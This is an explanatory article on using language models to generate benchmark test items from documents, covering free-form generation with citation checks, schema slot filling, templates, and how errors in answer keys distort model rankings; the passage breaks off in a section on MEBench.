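# Using language models to turn documents into test questions: templates, schemas and invented answers

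## From a source document to a test question

Automatic question generation means using a computer program to write questions from a source such as a text or a database. People first used it to quiz students. AI developers now also use it to test language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from very large amounts of text. One language model reads a document and writes questions with their answers. The developers then put those questions to other models and count how often the replies match the answers. A benchmark is a set of questions with a fixed way of scoring them. Model selection, training decisions and public leaderboards all depend on benchmarks, according to Land and Bikel (2026) in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*.

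The *Assessment Glossary* of NCME, a professional body for educational measurement, defines an item as a question, exercise or task to which the test taker responds. In tests of language models, a program does the marking, so the answer has to be stored with the question. An item in these tests is therefore one question together with its answer and, where there is one, the passage that supports it. *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?* (Brehme, Ströhle and Breu, 2025) gives an example in which the question asks for the capital of Switzerland, the answer is "Bern", and the passage is a sentence that names Bern as the capital.

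The answers to all the items make up the answer key, which researchers also call the ground truth. A scoring program checks each reply only against the key, so if the key has "Zurich" for the Swiss question, the program marks "Bern" wrong.

### Why builders stopped writing every test by hand

Making answer keys by hand takes many hours. For *ExtractBench* (2026), Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues had people read 35 PDF documents and record the correct values. This took 67.9 hours, including 56.1 hours on seven financial filings by US companies, or about eight hours per filing. Exam questions are also slow to write. In *ActuBench* (2026), a test of actuaries' knowledge, Schmidt explains that an expert has to make each question unambiguous, consistent and suitably difficult, which takes a long time even for a single examination committee. *YourBench* (2025) describes an open-source program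 that writes tests from any documents a user supplies. Producing substitutes for seven subjects of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, cost under $15 in model fees. That price covers drafting and automatic filtering, but not human checking.

Tests also become less useful over time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and the gaps between them are no larger than noise. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. An index near 1 means that the test no longer separates the top five models. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, and 42.9% of those released in the previous two years were already saturated.

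The count of 29 is less certain than it looks. Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error using the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, to stop very large tests from dominating. For top scores of 90% and 88% on 10,000 items, this gives an index of about 0.82; with the full number of items, the index is practically zero. When they reran the analysis with full numbers, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although the order of the benchmarks hardly changed. Saturation is a reason to want a cheap supply of replacement tests, but not by itself a reason to prefer machine-written ones. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and the fully synthetic ones are too new to judge.

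Public tests don't cover every document. Brehme and colleagues counted 87 existing question sets in their review of how retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is tested. In RAG, a system searches a document collection and gives the passages it finds to a language model. The most popular question sets draw on public knowledge that the model has probably already learned, so it can answer without reading the passages. A law firm that wants to know whether a system reads the firm's contracts correctly needs questions about those contracts, which a person or a program has to write. A related reason to write new questions is contamination, the presence of a test's questions, answers or source documents in a model's training data.

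### How an answer goes wrong

Hallucination usually means confident but unsupported output from a language model. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026), a test on electric power systems, uses the common division into factuality failures, which contradict verifiable facts, and faithfulness failures, which are inconsistent with the information supplied to the model. Faithfulness is the relevant standard for a test question built from a document, because the document determines the correct answer even where it is factually wrong.

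The word is still too broad for judging answer keys. Take a lease with a monthly rent of $1,850, a security deposit of $2,000 and no clause about pets. A model that reads it can fail in three different ways:

- Fabrication is a value or answer that nothing in the document supports, such as a pet deposit of $300.
- A grounded error is a wrong answer made of text that really occurs in the document, such as a monthly rent of $2,000.
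- An omission is a missing answer where the document has one, such as a blank for the rent.

Some errors are hard to classify. A rent of $1,580 is probably a copying mistake, but the figure appears nowhere in the lease, so it counts as a fabrication under these definitions. Ferguson and colleagues would call it an accuracy error, because they reserve "hallucination" for a value given where the correct entry is empty. Error rates from different papers therefore do not always measure the same thing.

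Keeping the faults separate is useful because a model can be good at avoiding one and bad at avoiding another. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Roig (2026) tested models on synthetic business documents, including leases, and mixed in questions about people and clauses that did not exist. On the middle-sized document collection, two models were about equally good at finding facts: Mistral-Large-3 answered 89.4% of the ordinary single-document questions correctly and Qwen3-Coder-480B answered 87.6%. But Mistral-Large-3 invented answers to 40.0% of the questions that had none, compared with 15.8% for Qwen3-Coder-480B. Mistral-Large-3 also invented more answers on the smaller and larger collections.

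### Schemas, slots and templates

One way to restrain a model is to give it a form to fill in. A schema is a fixed list of named fields, with the type and allowed values of each, that the model's output must follow. Each field is a slot, a place for one value from the document. The completed form usually comes as a JSON object. JSON is a plain-text notation that puts names and values in pairs between curly braces, and for the lease it might look like this:

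```
{"tenant": "Ana Ruiz", "monthly_rent": 1850,
 "deposit": 2000, "pet_deposit": null}
```

The schema for this object would require text for the tenant, numbers for the rent and the deposit, and either a number or null for the pet deposit. Null is an escape value, an allowed entry that lets the model leave a field unanswered. This differs from omitting the field from the output. Ferguson and colleagues count a missing field as an omission if the answer key has a value for it, and a number as a hallucination if the answer key has null.

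Constrained decoding can make a model follow the schema by blocking every token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the format. But the schema only specifies the format, so any number in the rent slot satisfies it, including a wrong one.

A template is a question written in advance with blanks, such as "What is the monthly rent in the lease signed by [tenant]?" Filling the blank with "Ana Ruiz" and entering 1850 in the answer key turns the template into a test item.

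### Question generation before 2023

Templates are much older than language models. Wolfe (1975), in *An Aid to Independent Study Through Automatic Question Generation (AUTOQUEST)*, described a program for the US Navy, whose personnel often had to learn new equipment from manuals without an instructor. Wolfe first tried a general-purpose grammatical parser, but it failed on half of the sentences and analysed only about 60% of the rest correctly, so Wolfe replaced it with a table of stored patterns. Where a sentence had the form "A so that B", the program produced the question "Why A?" and stored "So that B" as the expected answer. One line of a programming manual became "Why does the dd name identify a DD statement?" A student passed by using more than half of the long words in the expected answer. About 68% of the questions were satisfactory, and the others were ungrammatical or inappropriate.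 Even when a question was poor, its expected answer was wording from the manual, so the program could not invent facts.

*Linguistic Considerations in Automatic Question Generation* (2014) reports that most systems used this approach for nearly four decades, rearranging one sentence at a time by rule. According to *A Syntactic Approach to Domain-Specific Automatic Question Generation* (2017), template questions were usually grammatical, but systems that worked from sentence structure covered more of the text. Rules written for one subject worked badly on others, which *Towards Automatic Generation of Questions from Long Answers* (2020) gives as a reason why researchers turned to trained generators. Schmidt traces these generators to Du, Shao and Cardie, who trained a neural network on pairs of sentences and questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset of questions that people wrote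 about Wikipedia passages. *Asking Questions the Human Way* (2020) describes the usual "answer-aware" method, in which the network receives the text with the answer's position marked and writes a question for it, so the answer comes from the source even if the question fits it poorly.

Large models that respond to written instructions changed this. By 2022, according to *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items* (2024), several groups were prompting them for reading-comprehension questions, with promising results. Until then, educational testing had relied on hand-written templates. One prompt could now return a question, its correct answer and plausible wrong options. In a study that Schmidt cites, teachers judged questions from InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, to be relevant and answerable, and most needed little or no editing. But the model now wrote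 the answer the same way it wrote the question, word by word, and nothing in that process ensures that the answer is based on the document.

Choosing the model that does best on exams is only a partial remedy. *BenchBench* (Zheng, 2026) had several models design tests and compared how well they did this with how well they answered test questions. The rank correlation between the two skills was about 0.37 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both.

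### An invented answer in the key

A model that fabricates an answer during a test should lose a mark. A fabricated answer in the answer key is much worse, because it affects every model's score. In NCME's terms, this is a systematic error, so running the test again or adding more models does not average it out.

Errors in the answer key can put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one. Suppose a fraction e of the answers in the key are wrong. If a model answers correctly with probability a on the questions where the key is right, and matches the key's wrong answer with probability m on the rest, its expected score is (1 − e) × a + e × m. With 5% of the key wrong, a model with a = 0.95 and m = 0 scores 90.3%, while a weaker model with a = 0.92 and m = 0.8 scores 91.4%. If m were the same for all models, the errors would not change their order.

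Models differ in this respect, sometimes by a lot. Land and Bikel studied items with probable labelling errors and found that one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. They suspect either contamination or excessive tuning to one benchmark, but cannot tell which from the responses alone. A model that wrote the key could plausibly have a high m too. This would be one source of self-bias, the extra score a model gets on a test that it wrote or labelled itself.

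Bad answer keys are not rare. For *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026), a test on indirect and playful Chinese online comments, people reviewed 6,395 model-written questions and removed 1,660, about 26%. Reasons included hallucinated details, ambiguity and questions that needed no context. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports an audit of MedCalc, a test of medical calculations. Some questions had no possible answer, but the key gave one anyway, so a model that rightly declined to answer was marked wrong. Land and Bikel found that errors in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had spread unchanged to later benchmarks derived from it.

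Builders take four approaches to keeping invented answers out of the answer key. Some let the model write freely but require it to quote the passage behind each answer, as *YourBench* does. Others fix the questions or fields beforehand and have the model only fill in slots. Roig starts with a database of facts, from which a program generates both the documents and the questions. Others hold that people must write or check every item. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote all 200 of their questions by hand, and two of them prepared the reference answers independently and then compared them. Builders disagree about whether a schema reduces invented answers, whether checks catch the errors that remain, whether a model has an advantage on a test it wrote, whether generated tests rank systems correctly, and whether the models had already seen the questions in training.

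## Letting a model write the question and quote its evidence

The main argument for letting a language model write test items freely is that writing a question with the document open is easier than answering it with the document closed. Majurski and Matuszek (2025) make this argument in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*. The generator, the model that writes the item, only has to turn a paragraph into a question and an answer, while the model under test gets only the question and has to answer from what it learned in training. Majurski and Matuszek liken this to NP problems, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. If the comparison holds, a generator need not be stronger than the models it tests. For example, a small model given Ana Ruiz's lease can write a question about her rent and store $1,850 as the answer, but even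 the strongest model would have to guess the amount without the lease.

Free writing also covers more of the document. Someone who writes templates for leases will think of rent, deposits and pets, but probably not of a clause that obliges the tenant to water the landlord's roses. A generator given that clause can write a question about it. The prompt in *YourBench* lists ten question types, from factual to counterfactual, and allows more questions for a richer passage. Given a news report about a man who disarmed a robber in a juice shop, one generator wrote a question that a template would be unlikely to cover, about how his actions had affected the community's view of him and its sense of security.

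But having the document open helps the generator only with what the document states. If a question needs a calculation or an inference, the generator has to work that out too, and it can make the same mistakes as the model under test. Majurski and Matuszek's prompt encourages such questions by asking for ones that would challenge even the best experts. They concede that the method is not yet suitable for measuring the strongest models. The generator's advantage also shrinks in a test of RAG, because the system under test can search the same documents. The difficulty then has to come from finding the right passage or combining several.

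### From document to draft item in YourBench

*YourBench* starts by converting web pages, PDFs and Word files into Markdown, a plain-text format that keeps headings, lists and tables. Another model adds written descriptions of any images.

The program then cuts the text into chunks, because models tend to overlook details in long inputs. It turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. Once a chunk passes a minimum length, the program ends it where two neighbouring sentences differ enough in meaning, or where one more sentence would make the chunk too long. For multi-hop questions, which need information from several places, it joins randomly chosen chunks from the document.

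Random picks may have little to do with each other, and a question that combines them can be artificial. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on building a family of open language models, describes an alternative. Its pipeline extracts passages with exact quotations, tags them with key terms, groups those from related documents, and has a model write questions about each group.

A chunk can also be hard to understand alone, for example if it contains only a table. YourBench therefore has a model summarize the whole document, usually in three to five sentences, and gives the generator this summary with the chunk. The generator can use the summary when writing the question, but it has to take its quotations from the chunk.

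Several generators from different companies receive the same input, and the program pools their items. The developers hope that this offsets the habits of any single model. Each item contains the generator's reasons for asking the question, the question type, the question, the answer, a difficulty estimate from 1 to 10 and a list of quotations. Without the reasons, type and difficulty, an item about the lease might look like this:

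```
{"question": "What monthly rent does Ana Ruiz pay?",
 "answer": "$1,850",
 "citations": ["The tenant shall pay a monthly rent of $1,850."]}
```

The developers ask for this JSON format only in the prompt. They avoid constrained decoding and similar mechanisms so that the program works with as many models as possible, and they discard replies it cannot parse. *ResearchQA* (2026), a test built on 494 scientific papers, instead enforces a schema when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the question, answer and evidence, and a program validates each row before saving it. The schema and validation prevent broken files, but they don't prevent wrong answers.

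### How the source check works

Models sometimes misquote, so *YourBench* compares every quotation with the chunk. For a quotation c and a chunk d, the program looks for the stretch of text s in d that resembles c most:

```
match(c, d)     = max over s in d of  2 × LCS(c, s) / (|c| + |s|)
grounding score = (match 1 + match 2 + ... + match N) / N
```

Here |c| and |s| are lengths in characters, N is the number of quotations, and LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence. This is the largest number of characters that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. An exact quotation has a match of 1. The paper multiplies the match by 100, but its threshold of 0.85 only makes sense on a scale from 0 to 1. The program keeps an item if its grounding score is above 0.85. An item without quotations scores 0.

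Suppose the lease says "The tenant shall pay a monthly rent of $1,850." and the generator copies the sentence but writes $1,580. Both sentences have 46 characters, and 45 of them match in order, since only one of the two swapped digits drops out. The match score is 2 × 45 / (46 + 46), or about 0.98. If the item also has a second quotation that is exact, its grounding score is about 0.99, so it passes easily, even if its answer is also $1,580. An appendix to the paper defines the match more strictly, counting only the longest unbroken run of matching characters, but the score is still 0.91.

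The tolerance is useful because line breaks and capital letters often change when a model copies text. But a wrong digit in a long sentence barely lowers the score, and for a lease or a financial filing the digits are usually the answer. A separate rule that figures must match exactly would catch these errors. Averaging can also let a poor quotation through. If two quotations are exact and a third scores only 0.60, the average is 0.87 and the item stays.

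A larger problem is that the formula never uses the answer. It checks that the quoted words occur in the chunk, but not that they support what the generator wrote, so a fabricated answer can come with a perfect quotation. A human review found about 85% of sampled questions valid. One of the rejected questions was about how many children a woman in a news story had. The answer, four, was correct, but the quotation was a nearby sentence about her positive outlook. Another rejected item, about a committee hearing on daycare rules, accurately quoted a witness's account of a baby's death but claimed that the death had been pivotal in strengthening opposition to the bill. That claim does not appear in the article, and the committee passed the bill by five votes to four.

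### Merging duplicates and marking free answers

Several generators given the same chunk often produce the same question. *YourBench* therefore converts the questions into embeddings and groups those with a similarity above 0.9, using the DBSCAN clustering algorithm. It keeps one item from each group and weights it by the group's size. If eight generators produced a question about Ana Ruiz's rent, the item kept counts eight times as much as a question that only one produced. The developers treat the group's size as a sign of importance, but it could equally be a sign that the question was obvious.

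The clustering compares only the questions, and the described procedure has no step that compares the answers. If seven generators produced $1,850 and one produced $1,580, the group would still yield a single item. Checking for such disagreements would take little extra work and could warn of an error in the answer key.

Free-text answers are harder to mark than a number or a letter. YourBench uses several language models as judges to compare the replies of two systems, A and B, on a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive score favours the reply shown first. Judges tend to favour the reply in one position, so they score each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the program takes half the difference between the two scores. If A deserves 0.3 and the first position adds 0.2, the judge gives 0.5 when A comes first and −0.1 when B does. Half the difference is 0.3, which removes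 the position effect. Reversing the order doesn't correct for an error in the stored answer, because the judges are instructed to prefer the reply closer to that answer.

### One question for each topic

A model that chooses what to ask may keep writing questions about the most obvious fact in a passage. To avoid this, Majurski and Matuszek's program treats each section of a document as a chunk and has a model list the topics in it that an expert should know. The same model then writes one question for each topic, with the chunk still available. One survey article on robotic hands produced about 30 chunks with an average of 7.7 topics each, for a total of 210 questions. With GPT-4.1, the most expensive model they used, an average run cost $16, about half for writing the test and half for giving it to other models.

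The generator also has to justify its answer. The justification is there only to guard against wrong answers and never appears in the test. In the format for open-ended questions, it comes before the answer, which is sensible because a language model writes from left to right, so reasoning that comes first can still change the answer. Unlike YourBench, this format has no separate field for quotations, so a program cannot look up the evidence in the source.

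Majurski and Matuszek then had Llama-4-Maverick, a model from Meta, score the answers from 1 to 10 with the source passage available. Answers from adequately sized generators averaged above 9.5, and those from the smallest models scored noticeably lower. The scores are useful for identifying inadequate generators, but they are weak evidence that an answer key is correct, partly because of the judging setup. Llama-4-Maverick was one of the generators, so it graded some of its own answers. It was also given the generator's justification, and a fluent argument may lead a judge to accept a wrong answer it would otherwise have caught. Finally, the instructions told it to assume that the information in the question was true, which makes false premises harder to catch.

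The average can hide wrong answers. If 95% of answers score 10 and the other 5% are plainly wrong and score 1, the mean is still 9.55. In the earlier example of a faulty key, a 5% error rate was enough to put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one.

Scores also depend on the judge. For *SPM-Bench* (2026), a test on scanning probe microscopy, four models from different companies rated the same 200 generated questions. On a scale from 1 to 5, their averages for answer correctness ranged from 4.03 (GPT-5.5) to 4.81 (Qwen 3.6 Max). All four rated the same answers, so the gap of almost 0.8 points comes from the judges, and the ratings don't show which judge is right. *SPM-Bench* still treats the ratings as strong evidence of near-expert quality.

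Majurski and Matuszek provide better evidence by reading 120 items themselves, 20 in each of six subjects. The open model gpt-oss-120b wrote the items from free textbooks.

| Subject | Correct question and answer | Fully supported by the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 20 | 20 |
| Chemistry | 18 | 15 |
| Computer science | 18 | 18 |
| Mathematics | 18 | 18 |
| Physics | 19 | 14 |
| Psychology | 18 | 19 |
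| Total (of 120) | 111 | 104 |

Nine faulty items in 120 is 7.5%, but the sample is small, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 14%. The reviewers were also checking their own method. Some of the faults support the concern about hard questions. One mathematics item asked for an equation with certain properties and stored a single example as the answer, although many others would also be correct. A physics item about bending forward against a wall got the torque wrong. Both this project and YourBench found that their tests ranked models much as human-written tests did, but errors in an answer key do not always change the ranking.

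### Making the questions resemble those of real users

A test question can have a correct answer and still be one nobody would ask. This matters most to a company testing whether a RAG system will serve its staff or customers. *Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings* (Filice, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes DataMorgana, a tool that lets the company specify the mix of questions and users in ordinary language.

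The company defines several sets of categories and gives each category a probability. One set might divide questions into short factual ones and open-ended ones, and another might divide users into experts and novices. For each item, the program picks a document at random, draws one category from every set, and puts the categories' descriptions into the prompt. If 25% of questions should be factual and half of the users are novices, about 12.5% of the items will be factual questions from novices. The default settings have five sets, which allow 64 combinations. They cover length, the style of a search query, whether users mention their own circumstances, and whether they share the document's vocabulary. For a page on the Amazon's average discharge, a user who knows the wording asks for the "average discharge", and a user who doesn't know it asks how much water runs through the river.

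DataMorgana's prompt has the model use the user profile when writing the question but ignore it when writing the answer. The answer should stay close to the document's wording and contain only claims that the document states or directly implies. The prompt has no instruction to quote the document.

Filice and colleagues compared DataMorgana with a fixed prompt in which only the document changed. On research papers about coronaviruses, the fixed prompt produced long, detailed questions, such as one on the main transmission routes in Wuhan and which of them mattered more. When DataMorgana was set to imitate biomedical experts' questions, the same model wrote "How deadly was COVID compared to SARS and MERS?" The experts' own questions were also short, for example "Where did SARS-CoV-2 originate?"

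The variety has a drawback. In the table, answerability is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of whether the question can be answered from the document. Repetition is the fraction of questions that share a four-word sequence with another question.

| Documents | Answerability, fixed prompt | Answerability, DataMorgana | Repetition, fixed prompt | Repetition, DataMorgana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus papers | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
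| Government, internal | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Government, for citizens | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Wikipedia | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

With a fixed prompt, the model can choose whatever question the document answers best, while DataMorgana may require a novice's open-ended question about a page poorly suited to one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote the questions and judged them. It used three grades, so the ratings are not percentages of answerable questions. A rating of 0.82 could mean that 18% of questions got the lowest grade or that 36% got the middle one. A generator is most likely to invent something for the answer key when the document cannot fully answer the question. Filice and colleagues left the answers for future work, so how often this happened is unknown.

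A description of users cannot replace their real questions either. In *chATLAS*, Egan, Elliot and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that searches the internal documents of ATLAS, a particle physics experiment at CERN. They had a model write test items while posing as students, experienced analysts and specialists, then checked every item automatically and inspected samples by hand. They acknowledge that these questions do not fully match real ones in variety, ambiguity or the need to combine several documents. They therefore added solved threads from the experiment's help forum, where real people had asked the questions. A new product has no such archive, so invented users may be the best available starting point.

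### Questions about "the text", trivial questions and answers from memory

Because a generator has the document available, it can easily write a question that is unclear to a reader who does not. *UNIDOC-BENCH* (2025), a test on documents with text and images, gives the example "What is the logo in the image?", which makes no sense without the image. A question that names a 2022 report by the Department of Energy is acceptable, because a system can search for that report.

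The YourBench prompt forbids phrases such as "as per the text", and Majurski and Matuszek use almost the same wording. Even so, one of their chemistry items began "Based on the descriptions provided" and asked how "the text" characterised two protective films. Both faulty computer science items also depended on a passage that the reader could not see. For *DR Pixel* (2026), a test of research systems that read documents as page images, a filter for such references removed about 2% of the drafts. These references are fairly easy to filter out, but vaguer forms of ambiguity are not. *NuclearQAv2* (2026), a test on nuclear science, forbids ambiguous and context-dependent questions in its prompt and still uses manual screening for ambiguity.

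Making a question self-contained can make it too easy. One of Majurski and Matuszek's generators produced a question about the year French ships defended the fortress of Louisbourg, but included where the fortress stood and why it mattered, so the question repeated nearly all of the source sentence. Longer questions tended to be easier for the tested models. GPT-4.1-mini wrote questions so detailed that every model scored close to 100%, so its test barely distinguished between them. *K2-Horizon* includes an automatic check that a question does not give away its answer.

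Other questions ask for very little. In one *YourBench* item, the source says that communication will be by email, and the question is how applicants will hear about their scholarship. The generator rated its difficulty at 6 out of 10, which suggests that such ratings don't identify easy questions well. Builders can instead give the questions to strong models and remove those the models answer correctly. For *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test of AI research assistants, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet tried every question, and the builders dropped the multiple-choice ones that both got right.

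This filter also keeps questions with wrong answers in the key, which look hard because good models "fail" them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have wrong keys, and both models solve 60% of the sound items but never match a wrong key. The filter then leaves 380 sound items and all 50 bad ones, raising the error rate from 5% to almost 12%. HeurekaBench rightly puts its manual check for hallucinations after the filter.

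Generators also add material from their training that isn't in the passage. Majurski and Matuszek found two forms of this. Microsoft's phi-4 often added unrelated material. For example, given a passage on Queen Victoria's lonely childhood, it produced a question about how the British Empire's educational policies shaped leadership qualities for the 21st century. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to extend the passage with facts from its training. Most of the unsupported physics items in the hand-checked sample were of this second kind, with correct answers that relied on formulas or facts missing from the passage.

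A correct addition hardly matters in a closed-book physics exam, even if the textbook page left out the formula, but it matters a great deal in a test of RAG, because a system that reports only what the documents say will lose marks. The addition can be very small. In the item on protective films, the passage said that chromium in stainless steel corrodes and forms "an oxide layer", and the generator's answer was "chromium oxide". That is the usual chemical description, but the reviewers marked it wrong because it changed the passage's wording. With old or widely known documents, even a reviewer may not notice which details came from the generator's training data instead of the passage. This is one reason the YourBench developers also assembled TEMPORA-0325, a collection of documents published after 1 March 2025.

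## Fixing the questions in advance and letting the model fill the slots

A model that writes a whole test item can add material that isn't in the source document to the question, the answer or the justification. Test builders can remove most of these opportunities by writing the questions themselves, with blanks, and asking the model only for the values. For an item about a fine, the model then supplies a name, a date and an amount. It cannot add a remark about how the fine affected public trust, because there is no slot for one.

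Short values are also easier to check than sentences. A program can check whether "2400" is a number and occurs in the text, but it cannot easily check whether a remark about public trust follows from a document. *PARSE* (Shrimal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes an extraction system built at Amazon that checks whether every required field is present, whether each value occurs in the source, and whether it obeys the schema's rules, such as those on date formats. If a check fails, the model receives the details and tries again. On a standard set of web pages, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 24.5% with the original schemas and constrained decoding, and 89.2% with the checks and retries added. The score also depended on correct formatting, so some of the gain may come from tidier output rather than more accurate extraction.

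The model doesn't have to work out the answer either. Once the values are in a table, ordinary code can count, add or compare them, whereas a model that writes its own questions has to do this itself.

### From an inspection notice to test items

Take this invented notice:

> On 12 March 2026, city inspectors visited a bakery operated by Delmar Foods. They recorded two violations: a blocked fire exit and an untested smoke alarm. The city fined the company $2,400. The company had not filed an appeal by 30 April.

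A builder who expects many such notices might write this schema:

```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "operator":        {"type": "string"},
   "inspection_date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
   "violations":      {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}},
   "fine_usd":        {"type": ["number", "null"]},
   "appeal_date":     {"type": ["string", "null"], "format": "date"}},
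 "required": ["operator", "inspection_date", "violations",
              "fine_usd", "appeal_date"]}
```

All five fields have to appear in the output, but the fine and the appeal date may be null. A model that reads the notice correctly returns this record:

```
{"operator": "Delmar Foods",
 "inspection_date": "2026-03-12",
 "violations": ["blocked fire exit", "untested smoke alarm"],
 "fine_usd": 2400,
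 "appeal_date": null}
```

The builder has also written two templates, each with a rule for the answer:

```
1. How much did the city fine [operator] after the inspection
   on [inspection_date]?
   Answer: fine_usd

2. How many days after the inspection on [inspection_date]
   did [operator] appeal?
   Answer: appeal_date minus inspection_date, in days
```

A program fills a template only if every slot it uses has a value. The first template produces a question about Delmar Foods with the answer $2,400, but the second produces nothing because the appeal date is null. Without this rule, the test would include a question about when the company appealed, although no appeal is mentioned in the notice.

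Suppose the builder forgets to allow null for the appeal date, so the schema requires a date. The notice contains only two. One is clearly the date of the inspection. The other, 30 April, is in the same sentence as the word "appeal", so a model that has to enter something will probably enter that. This would be a grounded error, and it would pass all three checks that Shrimal and colleagues describe, because the value is a valid date and occurs in the text.

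For the second template, the code then subtracts 12 March from 30 April and stores 49 days as the answer to a question about an appeal that the notice never reports. The number 49 doesn't appear in the notice, but a correct computed answer usually wouldn't either, so searching the source for the answer doesn't help. Only a check that the sentence reports an appeal on 30 April would catch the mistake.

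Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, found that required fields lead many models to invent values when the document has none. *Padding to k* (2026) reports that a minimum list length, such as three violations here, leads models to pad the list.

Allowing null is the obvious fix, but the model also has to know when to use it. The name "appeal_date" could mean the day of an appeal or the deadline for one. A description such as "the day on which the operator filed an appeal; null if the notice reports none" makes the meaning clear. *EviStreams* (2026), which describes a system for extracting data from medical studies, reports that removing the hints, rules and examples from the fields of one form about oral cancer lowered Claude's macro-F1 from 0.724 to 0.247. Macro-F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both wrong and missing values. On most other forms the richer descriptions brought only modest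 gains, so they seem to help most where a field's name is ambiguous.

The empty-slot rule also has a drawback. It removes every question about missing information, and these are the ones that show whether a model invents answers. A builder could keep them and store "the notice reports no appeal" as the answer to the second template. But then anything the extracting model missed would become an error in the answer key. If it overlooked the $2,400 fine, the key would list no fine, and every model that found the fine would lose a mark. Under the original rule, the same oversight would only remove one question from the test.

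### How slot errors add up

The first template uses three slots, and an error in any of them spoils the item. A wrong amount puts a wrong answer in the key, and a wrong operator or date makes the question refer to an inspection that never happened. If each of k slots is wrong with probability e, and the errors are independent, the share of spoiled items is:

```
share of wrong items = 1 - (1 - e)^k
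```

Here e is the error rate of a single slot, not of the whole answer key. With e = 3% and k = 3, the share is 1 − 0.97³, or about 8.7%, well above the 5% in the earlier example of a faulty key.

Independence means that an error in one slot doesn't change the chance of an error in another. Real errors probably cluster, because a bad scan or a confusing table can spoil several values at once. The share of wrong items would range from 3% if the three slots always failed together to 9% if they never did, so the formula's 8.7% is close to the worst case.

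*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026), a paper on storing facts for AI systems, applies the same reasoning to whole records. It replaces the single error rate with the accuracy of each field given that all earlier fields are correct, so the calculation doesn't assume that errors are independent. If that accuracy is 97% for each of 20 fields, the whole record is correct only 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, of the time. Errors can also spread, because the model sees its earlier values when it writes later ones. Test builders are less affected than this figure suggests, because each question needs only the slots in its template. If one field is wrong, the questions that don't use it are still sound.

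The same paper calculates that a second attempt at each field would raise the share of correct records from 54% to 98%. This assumes that the checks catch every wrong value and that the second attempt is independent of the first. Neither assumption holds for the appeal date. The value "30 April" passes the checks, so there is no second attempt, and even if there were one, the same model might well repeat the mistake.

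An error rate of 3% per slot is realistic for easy fields and optimistic for others. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), the small open model gpt-oss:20b extracted data from ultrasound reports on endometriosis. It was correct on 97.3% of date fields and 92.7% of number fields, and did worse on free text and categories. For a template with one date and two numbers, the formula would give 1 − 0.973 × 0.927², or about 16% of questions wrong. The true share of wrong questions would be lower, because many of the errors were omissions, which the empty-slot rule turns into missing questions.

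### K2Q: templates filled with human annotations

Templates were common in document tests before builders trusted language models to fill the slots. *What is the value of {templates}?* (Zmigrod, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) describes K2Q, a collection made at JPMorgan from five existing datasets of receipts, invoices, forms and charity reports. People had already marked values such as names, dates and totals in these documents. Earlier projects had turned such annotations into questions with a single template, "What is the value for the {key}?" The K2Q team instead wrote 138 templates, each for a particular dataset, and produced more than 300,000 questions about over 12,000 documents.

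Some templates use one value to identify another, as in a question about the annual earnings of the charity with a given number. Others produce yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "no". To write a false statement, the program replaces the true value with another from the same field, a related field or the same document. If two items on a receipt both cost $10, the program skips the question of which item cost $10. It can detect this ambiguity by counting the items at that price, whereas a model writing questions freely would have to detect it without a template.

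Three reviewers independently checked questions from 25 documents, and a fault counted if at least two reported it. The error rate was 5.52%, which corresponds to 24 faulty questions out of about 435.

| Cause | Share of sampled questions |
|---|---|
| Wrong annotation in the original dataset | 2.76% |
| Faulty cleaning of the text | 1.38% |
| Badly designed template | 1.15% |
| Other, such as misread characters | 0.23% |

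Only about a fifth of the faults came from the templates. Most came from the values, although people had supplied them. This fits the case for templates reasonably well, since a few people can review 138 questions carefully, but it also means the test's reliability depends mainly on whoever or whatever fills the slots. The reviewers agreed only moderately on what counted as a fault, and they included minor ones such as capitalisation errors, so the share of wrong answers was probably below 5.52%.

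### MEBench and CorpusQA: answers from a database

Newer systems have language models fill the slots and a database compute the answers. *MEBench* (Lin, 2025) uses this method for questions about many entities (people, places or things) at once, such as how many fellows of the ACM, a computing society, are from MIT. GPT-4 proposes the entities for a topic and the attributes worth recording, and a program retrieves the entities' Wikipedia pages. A small open model, Mistral-7B, reads the pages and fills a table with one row per entity and one column per attribute. GPT-4 then puts entities and attributes into templates such as "How many [entities] have [specific property value]?" A database query in SQL computes the answer from the table.

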